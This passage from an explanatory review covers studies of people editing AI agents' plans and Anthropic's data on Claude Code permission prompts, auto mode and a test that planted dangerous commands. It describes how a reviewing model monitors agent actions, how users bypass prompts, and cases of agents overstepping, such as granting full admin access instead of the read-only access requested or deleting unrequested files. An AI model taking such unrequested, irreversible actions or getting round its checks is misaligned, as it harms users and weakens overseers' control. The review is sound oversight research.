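Most of the gap comes from adding a missing step and merging parallel steps. When only a step's description is wrong, the planner can fix it without the rest of the plan, and partial rewriting did slightly better. But a new step needs a source for its inputs and must pass its result to the steps that use it. Merging two parallel steps also changes their connections to the steps around them. A planner given only the selected part has to make these changes without information about what the other steps do, as with the saving per visit.

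The partial rewriter also had to leave the connections between the selected part and the rest of the plan unchanged. When He and colleagues removed this restriction, accuracy fell to 18.7% if the planner couldn't read the rest of the plan and was 50.6% if it could. The planner needed more information, and letting it change the connections made the results worse.

They also tried having the planner read the whole plan and write a list of small edits, which the software applied one at a time. This gives the user a record of every change, but later edits depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil the rest. The method scored 55.3%, but that excludes 53 of the 250 attempts because they included an edit the software couldn't apply. Counting those as wrong lowers the score to about 44%. The same adjustment lowers the score for partial rewriting only slightly, to about 54%.

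Rewriting only part of a plan leaves the rest exactly the same. This advantage was small in the benchmark, because for every type of repair, a planner that rewrote the whole plan still left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average. The participant who feared unpredictable changes may have overestimated the risk. But the benchmark's messages about the whole plan identified steps by number, and vaguer messages could lead to more unwanted changes.

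Even one unwanted change can matter, and the user has to find it. One participant asked to see the differences after each revision, and He and colleagues recommend showing changes before the user accepts them. With such a display, rewriting the whole plan would probably be the better default, since users could see what else had changed. He and colleagues also suggest automatic warnings about disconnected steps and mismatched inputs. These would catch some of the failures in the benchmark, but not the mistake in the aquarium plan, where every step was connected correctly.

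The benchmark's faults were artificial, in that each plan had been damaged in one way and came with a message giving the right fix. He and colleagues therefore also collected 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced without deliberate damage. Many had several interrelated faults, mostly wrong connections and mismatched inputs. A newer model, GPT-5.4, simulated the user and wrote the feedback. Rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer for 20 of the 51, while rewriting only a part did so for one. The simulated user had to choose which part to select and say how to fix it, so some of these failures were due to poor selections.

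GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans in 200 attempts. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini only five. As planners improve, users will have fewer errors of this kind to correct, and they may become less willing to look for them. But better planning won't supply users' preferences, such as which shops they dislike or which parts of a project they want to do themselves. Magentic-UI's participants mostly edited plans to add such preferences, whereas AMBIPOM's study and benchmark tested how well people and models repair mistakes.

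## An experiment on taking part in planning and execution

The lab studies of Cocoa, Magentic-UI and AMBIPOM had at most 16 participants each, too few to show whether editing a plan improves the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 248 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 participants. In the first group, the agent planned and carried out every task alone, and participants only said whether they trusted it. The second group could edit the plan before the agent started. The third could correct each action while the agent carried out the plan, and the fourth could do both. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulation, with no real payments or travel.

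### The tasks and how the study scored them

Every participant did six tasks. People in a small pilot study had rated three of them as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair. The less risky tasks were setting alarms, booking flights between London and Amsterdam, and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plans were faulty for all three riskier tasks and correct for the other three, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

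Each plan was a numbered list of main steps with smaller steps under them, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. Participants who took part in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who took part in execution saw each action before it ran. They could approve it, ask for a different one, or choose an action from a list and fill in the details themselves.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju graded the plans from 1 to 5. A plan scored 1 if it missed part of the request and 2 if it covered the request but broke the format, for instance by putting two actions in one main step. It scored 3 if at least one action was wrong for the task, 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete and correct. They also checked whether the agent reached the right result, ignoring harmless extra actions such as an unnecessary flight search. The table gives the share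 of correct results in each group.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | User involved in neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
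| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Taking part helped with some tasks and did harm in others.

### A plan that few people repaired

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The first main step of the agent's plan is to log in to the account. The second, "conduct foreign exchange transactions", lists both the purchase and the sale. Because the agent performs only one action per main step, it logs in, buys the euros and stops without making the sale.

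A participant in the execution-only group could inspect the purchase and correct it, but had no way to add the missing sale. Nobody in that group got the right result. A participant in the planning-only group could click "Split step" next to the sale, which moved it into a new third step. The agent would then log in, buy the euros and sell the dollars. Only 10% of this group got the right result.

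The low figure is understandable, since the plan mentions both transactions with the right amounts and is wrong only because it breaks the one-action rule, which participants had learned in a short tutorial. The last step of the TV repair plan sends the user the reservation number, as the user had asked. But the agent had no action for sending it, and in the paper's sample run it requested the repair a second time instead. To fix the plan, participants had to delete a step that appeared to do what they wanted.

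These two tasks therefore tested whether people could apply the rules of an unfamiliar system at least as much as whether they could judge a plan. Other agents may also have rules that a plan doesn't reveal. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the agent's predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan. In the currency task, users would have seen a single purchase beside a step that described two transactions.

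### Good plans that people made worse

In the alarm task, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's original plan needed no repair. The agent succeeded 95% of the time when working alone, compared with 75% when participants could edit the plan but not the actions. Average plan scores also fell on the flight and Japan tasks, where the original plans were perfect.

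The paper doesn't report which edits were harmful. The first step of the alarm plan was headed "Set the alarm for every day", but the details below it correctly specified Monday to Friday, so some people may have tried to fix a step that already worked. Across all six tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Someone who deletes a step because it looks unnecessary may also delete a date or time the agent needs.

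It is uncertain how much editing harmed the plans. The alarm plans averaged 4.3 in the planning-only group and 4.8 in the group that took part in both stages. Both groups had the same editing tools, so much of that difference is probably chance. The study also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only people who could edit plans could have produced that many, so excluding them makes editing look slightly less harmful than it was.

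### Errors that appeared only during execution

The plan for Japan was correct, and its second step was to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose. When the agent ran alone, it made the choice itself and usually picked the first itinerary, which didn't match the request, instead of the second, which did. Only 6% of these runs succeeded.

Participants who took part in execution could see the agent's choice and change it. Their success rate rose to between 22% and 23%, but most still ended up with a wrong result.

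This was the only task on which taking part in execution produced a statistically significant improvement. He, Demartini and Gadiraju conclude that taking part in execution brings more consistent benefits than taking part in planning. Their conclusion seems right about where the harm occurred, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. On average, the execution-only group did no better than the group that only watched. The analysis behind the conclusion also left out plans that participants had made worse by editing.

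Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Taking part in planning raised participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in execution raised their ratings of effort. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in, and the group that only watched was the most confident.

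### Whether people trusted the right plans

Lower confidence would be useful if people lost it mainly when the agent was wrong. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how often a system is right. He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, then compared the answer with the plan's score:

- calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan that scores 5, or distrusts a plan that scores below 5
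- calibrated trust = 0 otherwise

The average score was about 0.50 in all four groups. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored the same, because half of the original plans were correct. The researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging a program might.

The published scores imply that participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the faulty ones and about 87% of the correct ones. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

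The measure has its own problems, however. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time. A participant who trusted the plan was usually right about the outcome, yet that trust counted as a mistake. Trusting the Japan plan, which scored 5, counted as correct, even though the agent working alone nearly always got a wrong result. A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish someone who is fairly sure from someone who is certain. It would be better to ask participants for a probability and check whether, for example, about 80% of the plans they rated 80% likely to work did work.

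He, Demartini and Gadiraju separately compared people's trust in the agent's execution with whether the result was correct, which avoids the mismatch between a plan's score and its outcome. Taking part in execution didn't improve this measure either. On the Japan task, 37% of people who had watched the agent work alone judged the result correctly, compared with 38% of those who had taken part only in execution. Across the six tasks, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at these judgements.

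### What better agents would change

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model when the paper came out in 2025. It failed 235 of the 717 times it had a perfect plan, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or didn't produce a usable action. Current models should make far fewer of these mistakes. An agent that can take several actions for one step would also complete both currency transactions without anyone splitting the plan.

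If AI systems planned better, unnecessary edits would do more harm overall. Suppose that letting users edit repairs 10% of faulty plans, as in the currency task, and ruins 20% of good ones, as in the alarm task. If 10 plans in 100 are faulty, editing repairs one and ruins 18. At these rates, editing improves results overall only when more than two-thirds of the plans are faulty. The rates are only illustrative, because these two tasks had unusually clear effects, but with other rates better planning would still make editing less beneficial overall. Users would still need to edit plans to add their own preferences.

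A better model can still produce convincing work that is wrong. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour to predict which employees would leave a company, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions mentioned that the data didn't record who had left. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it invented a stand-in for leaving from the same columns it then used to make its predictions, so the model's apparent accuracy of at least 90% was almost meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this fault.

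### Expertise and the chance to test

No direct replication of *Plan-Then-Execute* seems to have appeared by October 2026, but later studies help explain when people do catch an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each do six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that automatic checks reported, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

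Participants readily noticed the faults that the checks reported, but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones, about 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in Python fixed about 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

*Plan-Then-Execute* likewise found no link between people's experience with language models and how well they did the tasks. It didn't measure knowledge of the subject, and a task like setting an alarm requires very little. Together, the two studies suggest that knowing the subject helps people oversee an agent more than experience with AI does, although the Python study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

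Before handing the work in, the programmers could also test the code on their own examples, reread the requirements and ask the agent questions. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to finish editing a plan before they saw any results, and couldn't return to it afterwards. One of them wanted to plan, test, observe and then plan again. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and about six minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the fault.

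Noticing one error doesn't necessarily keep people alert for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained a visible one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

Experts may complete less of a task than novices because they delegate less. In the employee study, experts more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices delegated more of the important decisions. Ma and colleagues found that people who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid analysis. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 participants,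 so Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

Taking part can also make people trust a system too little. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* follows up an earlier experiment in which people who corrected a system's errors came to underestimate its accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. The new results suggest that this effect comes from the act of correcting, whether or not people think the system uses their corrections. The system's errors in the follow-up were obvious, and people may remember an error better after spending time on it. The faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* looked reasonable, so many participants may never have noticed the errors.

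### Whether benchmarks test a user's control

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, rather than with experiments on hundreds of people. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* examines whether benchmarks measure a user's control over the process. Two trained coders, who were not among the paper's authors, scored each benchmark as follows:

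- **0:** it scores only the final output.
- **1:** it includes some process, such as tool calls, but the user has weak or indirect control over it.
- **2:** it explicitly tests whether the user can influence, inspect, constrain or redirect the process.

The main audit covered ten benchmarks plus JudgeBench, which tests AI judges and served as a comparison. τ-bench, the customer-service test that Cao and colleagues used, scored 1 for its use of tools and a written policy. The other ten scored 0, as did five additional benchmarks, including the well-known collections HELM and MMLU-Pro. That made 15 of 16 with a score of 0, and none scored 2. A benchmark got no credit for having a model write out its chain of thought, because the user can't steer it.

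The total partly reflects which benchmarks the researchers chose. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, wasn't designed to measure control over a process, so its score of 0 isn't much of a criticism. It matters more that three of the four benchmarks built around interaction also scored 0. These three test whether a model remembers a user's safety needs, asks for clarification when it should, and works with a partner on a puzzle. The audit is good evidence that these popular tests barely measure process alignment, but it can't show that no suitable test exists.

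The same paper reports a small experiment on whether developers can get models to offer this control. The researchers instructed three models to propose a plan and wait for approval before answering, then scored the replies on the same scale. On 12 vague requests, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.5, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 4 Scout 0. A reply that announced its steps and then carried them out without waiting could score only 1. A developer who adds a planning instruction therefore needs to check that the model waits for approval.

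AgentMonBench, a newer benchmark from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), comes closer to testing inspection. It scores whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent didn't point out to the user, and locate evidence the user can check. It doesn't test whether the user understands the evidence or can change the choice.

A model could earn a 2 for showing its plan and waiting, even if its users then approve a plan that buys the euros and never sells the dollars. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the task recovers. Such a test needs human participants, so repeating it for every new model is slow and expensive, which is probably one reason so few benchmarks attempt it.

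## From approving every action to approving few: Claude Code

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had six short plans to review, but a programmer who works with an agent all day may have to judge dozens or hundreds of single actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve or refuse every file edit and command before it ran. These requests are called permission prompts. During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of them with an automatic check, and it published a lot of data on how people use step-by-step control.

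Suppose a user asks Claude Code to correct the date format on an invoice. The agent may ask to edit the template, run a test, install a package the test needs, and run the test again. In principle, these requests give the user more control than a plan does, because the user sees each exact command just before it runs, when a refusal still prevents any harm. But they also interrupt the user four times for one small correction.

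### How auto mode replaced most prompts

At first, users who were tired of the prompts could either confine the agent to a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious to maintain, or turn the prompts off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode as a middle option.

In auto mode, a second model reviews actions that could do serious damage before they run, such as most commands and any change outside the project's folder. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

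According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and developers using the Claude API still had to switch it on. On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

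One of Anthropic's examples shows what the second model is for. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole account. A check of the result could easily have missed the problem, because the employee would have been able to read the billing data. Auto mode blocked the action because the role granted far more access than the employee had requested.

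### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't establish this. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, which is an approval rate of 97%. If 20 of the actions were bad and the user refused all of them, along with ten harmless ones, the user caught every bad action. If 100 were bad and all 30 refusals were among them, the user missed 70. Nobody can calculate the share of bad actions that users catch without knowing how many were bad, and Anthropic thinks that most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

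The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the more cautious users may have changed their settings.

Those settings are better evidence that people found the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Many of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which let the agent do almost anything without further approval. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

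A rule that approves one harmless command is a sensible way to save time, so these figures don't all reflect carelessness. But they change what auto mode should be compared with, because a second model adds a check for users who had already turned off the prompts. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

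### Why people object to plans more often

Users refused 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people look more closely at plans.

There are good reasons why users might consider a plan more carefully than a single command. A shop's owner can have an opinion about a plan to rebuild the checkout page by replacing its payment provider, but not about a command within that plan that searches 40 files for the old provider's name. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, and some ask for a plan because they want to discuss the approach first.

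The 39% doesn't measure how well users detect faulty plans either. A user may refuse a sound plan just to add a preference, as participants in the Magentic-UI study did when they edited theirs. Users may also approve faulty plans, and many of the plans that people trusted in *Plan-Then-Execute* were faulty. Anthropic's figure is encouraging for process alignment because it shows that many people will influence the method when given the chance at this level of detail, but it doesn't show whether the work improved.

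Users refused 3% of prompts, and some of those refusals must have been about preference instead of danger. For example, a user might refuse to install a package because they already have one that does the same job. The second model would normally have no reason to block that installation, so in auto mode the user can only object later, if at all.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure detection directly, Anthropic needed actions it knew to be bad. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous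 could happen. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
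| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't discuss whether requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would help, but the table shows that it would have added little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone, and users would again have to answer every prompt. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where a second opinion was needed. A careful reviewer would presumably stop more, but the study can't show how many.

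Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Fatigue is the likely explanation if the timing was random, but otherwise the later group may have contained more hasty people.

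About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even before they had much time to become tired, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the 13.6%. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may have treated clicking "approve" as part of the job. Either way, showing fewer prompts alone would not have solved most of the problem in this study.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a command than somebody paid to work in a test environment, and knows better what the project needs. The testers did know somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for programmers working on their own projects, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode's 89%.

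The 89% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own staff's work, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The software changed between the two tests, but together they make it unlikely that auto mode did well merely by blocking many actions.

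Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study, and published the result in its announcement of the new default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, and people could have done better on a different selection, for example one with commands that only someone who knows which server is which would recognise as dangerous. The gap is so large that a less favourable test would probably still find a gap. The result would be much more convincing if an outside group measured it, preferably with programmers working on their own code.

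The result also matters for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. The earlier calculation was based on users approving an unwanted action without reading it half the time. In this study about 86% did, and at that rate asking prevents very little harm.

### Results from real projects

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from people who had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Actions rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

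This comparison is weaker than it looks, because flagged sessions are a small and unusual part of the total. Manual approval would be safer overall if auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

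People also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had been advising them to review high-stakes work by hand. If they followed the advice, manual sessions would more often have involved production systems, where mistakes do the most harm. That alone could produce a difference in the direction Anthropic found.

The same problem affects the claim about productivity. Among customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Programmers who adopt a new mode early are probably already more active, and they may have work that suits long unattended runs, such as updating hundreds of similar web pages. To estimate the effect of auto mode, Anthropic would need to assign people to it at random, or at least compare the same people before and after they switched. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure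 their quality or how long colleagues spent reviewing them.

### Watching instead of approving

Before auto mode existed, many users had already moved away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

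Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn here runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving actions in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

The change in supervision is plausible, but the two trends don't prove that experienced users watch closely. A user who gets a prompt before every action can object by refusing approval, while a user without prompts has to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could therefore be objections that users previously made by refusing approval. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's original settings pushed new users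 towards approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Those turns include both ones that went well while users watched and ones that nobody watched.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for interrupting. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, which is process alignment during the work. In 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted.

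Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and only 11% of the stops were to get approval for an action. A question such as "Should I fix the old report or write a new one?" gives the user a say in the method without asking them to read commands. The value of such questions depends on whether the agent notices that there is a choice, and Anthropic admits that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

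Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides some data from outside Anthropic, using records of Claude Code sessions at companies that buy Jellyfish's software analytics. It defines supervision as the share of a turn in which the human is active, and counts 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of the shortest 90% of turns. Long turns with low supervision also produced about 11 times as much new code as long turns with high supervision.

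Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. Jellyfish starts a new turn whenever the human does something, so a turn can become very long only if the human does very little. The records capture only keyboard activity, so someone reading the agent's work counts as absent. Jellyfish can't distinguish a user who stops the agent from one who adds helpful information. It also saw some long turns in which the agent was only waiting for automatic tests to finish. The data confirm that long runs without human input are common outside Anthropic's own reports, but they don't show that users had stopped supervising those runs.

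### How much of the method users decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. But planning includes choosing an approach, which is part of the method, and execution includes choosing a programming language, which Terry and colleagues put under specification. Users therefore seem to have kept a good deal of control over the general method while leaving the details to Claude, as the refusals of plans and prompts also suggest.

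Each decision counts equally in these percentages, however important it is. A user who insists that customer data stay on the company's own server has made one decision, while the agent that then names 30 variables may have made many. A transcript also can't show whether the user was happy to delegate a choice or never noticed there was one.

An average session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So even users who decided most of the details let Claude take several actions at a time, and few can have been directing it command by command.

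Claude Code did more work per message for people who knew more about the subject. It took about 12 actions per message in sessions that the model rated as expert, compared with five in novice sessions. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the two groups, such as the kind of work they did. After Anthropic adjusted for these, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions per message, or roughly 40% more from novice to expert.

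Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, and a model judged that the user had achieved their aim. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts, and novices were much more likely to give up without producing any code. This fits what Dissanayake and colleagues found among Python programmers.

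The evidence is somewhat circular, because the model rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected Claude. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether anyone later used the code. Still, the results support the idea that interrupting an agent takes more knowledge than refusing a permission prompt, because users have to work out for themselves which step to question.

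### Agents that wait for people

Auto mode is the default for all Anthropic staff, so permission prompts are no longer their main obstacle. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

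News reports differ on what the 80% refers to. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as the share of delays in Claude sessions that came from waiting for a person, which could be true even if there was very little waiting overall. Inc. Russia and Business Today describe it as a share of session time. Hochstein's (2026) blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* also supports that reading, since he says the agents spent more time waiting for human input than working.

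Even without permission prompts, an agent still has to wait for a person when it finishes a task, has a question about the aim, or needs its work judged. Some of this waiting is harmless. If an employee starts five agents before a meeting and returns an hour later, the agents may have been idle for most of the hour, but the employee has lost nothing. Hochstein, who writes about how software systems fail, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) likewise cautions that the six-to-one ratio measures running time, not useful work.

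The amount of text is a more serious limit on supervision. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that someone reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read what agents in marketing and communications produced in a week, 43 hours for finance, and 424 hours for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading that at the same speed would take nearly ten minutes, but most turns are over in about 45 seconds.

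Users don't need to read all of it, but they do need to know which parts matter, and the agents don't help much with this. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein relates this to an old problem in research on automation. The agents lack a good team member's sense of what the others are doing, and they don't save minor questions for a convenient moment.

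Employees have responded by managing the agents, partly with other agents. One agent sorts requests from the rest, and in some cases one reviews another's output. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. So some of the attention people no longer give to approval prompts goes into managing agents, and a fair comparison of manual approval with auto mode should include that work.

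Users may also become worse at supervising agents as the agents improve. Inc. Russia quotes a Drexel University professor who warns that when a system works reliably for months, employees can learn that checking rarely changes anything, yet everyone still expects them to step in when it fails. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that some worried about losing the skills they need to write and criticize code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." If these worries are justified, users who rely on interrupting will gradually become less able to tell when to interrupt.

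### What users lose and keep without prompts

Suppose a photographer asks an agent to tidy her website. The agent rebuilds the gallery with a library she dislikes because it makes pages slow, and it deletes a folder of old pictures that no page uses. With permission prompts, she could refuse both. If she only watches, she may notice the library while the agent is still working, tell it to use another, and lose a few minutes. But the pictures will already be gone by the time she notices the deletion.

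Interrupting works well only for choices that the user can reverse. Auto mode provides some protection against the others. The second model should block the deletion, since it's irreversible and the photographer never asked for it. It has no reason to block the library, which is harmless. The agent can make changes inside the project's folder without any review, because a user who keeps earlier versions can undo them. Auto mode thus replaces the protection that permission prompts gave, but users can still express preferences about the method only by watching, reading the result or giving instructions beforehand.

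The loss is smaller than it sounds for someone who was approving 97% of prompts, and larger for the few who read every command. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and that it can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement still recommends that users review changes to important production systems themselves.

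Users can also ask for a plan first, which they can reject, and they can return to manual approval at any time. Companies can add their own prohibitions, which the second model should enforce even if an employee asks for an exception. These prohibitions are firmer than Lemkin's freeze, but they still depend on a model to apply them.

In the autonomy study, Anthropic also argues that a law requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its later test with the planted commands supports the argument against requiring approval for every action. The proposed alternative is harder to apply. An inspector can easily check whether a product shows an approval prompt, but whether a user is in a position to intervene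 depends on what they know, what they can see and how much time they have. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where effective oversight required, among other things, knowing enough about what the system could do and observing it enough.

Software is also an easy case because programmers can run the code, compare versions and reverse a bad change. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving actions to watching the agent may be slower or take another form where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. A user has few useful moments to interrupt an agent that drafts a will or files a tax return, and may not learn of a mistake for years.

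The prompts that remain have to work better than those in Anthropic's test. The photographer could let the agent edit freely and have it ask for approval only before deletions and changes to the live site. She would see perhaps two prompts in an afternoon instead of fifty. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so she may not read the prompts even if they are rare. A prompt that states the consequence in plain words, such as "This permanently deletes 212 photographs, and there is no backup", would give her a better chance of noticing the danger than the bare command. Researchers could test this with Anthropic's method.

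## Experts who chose their methods with an agent

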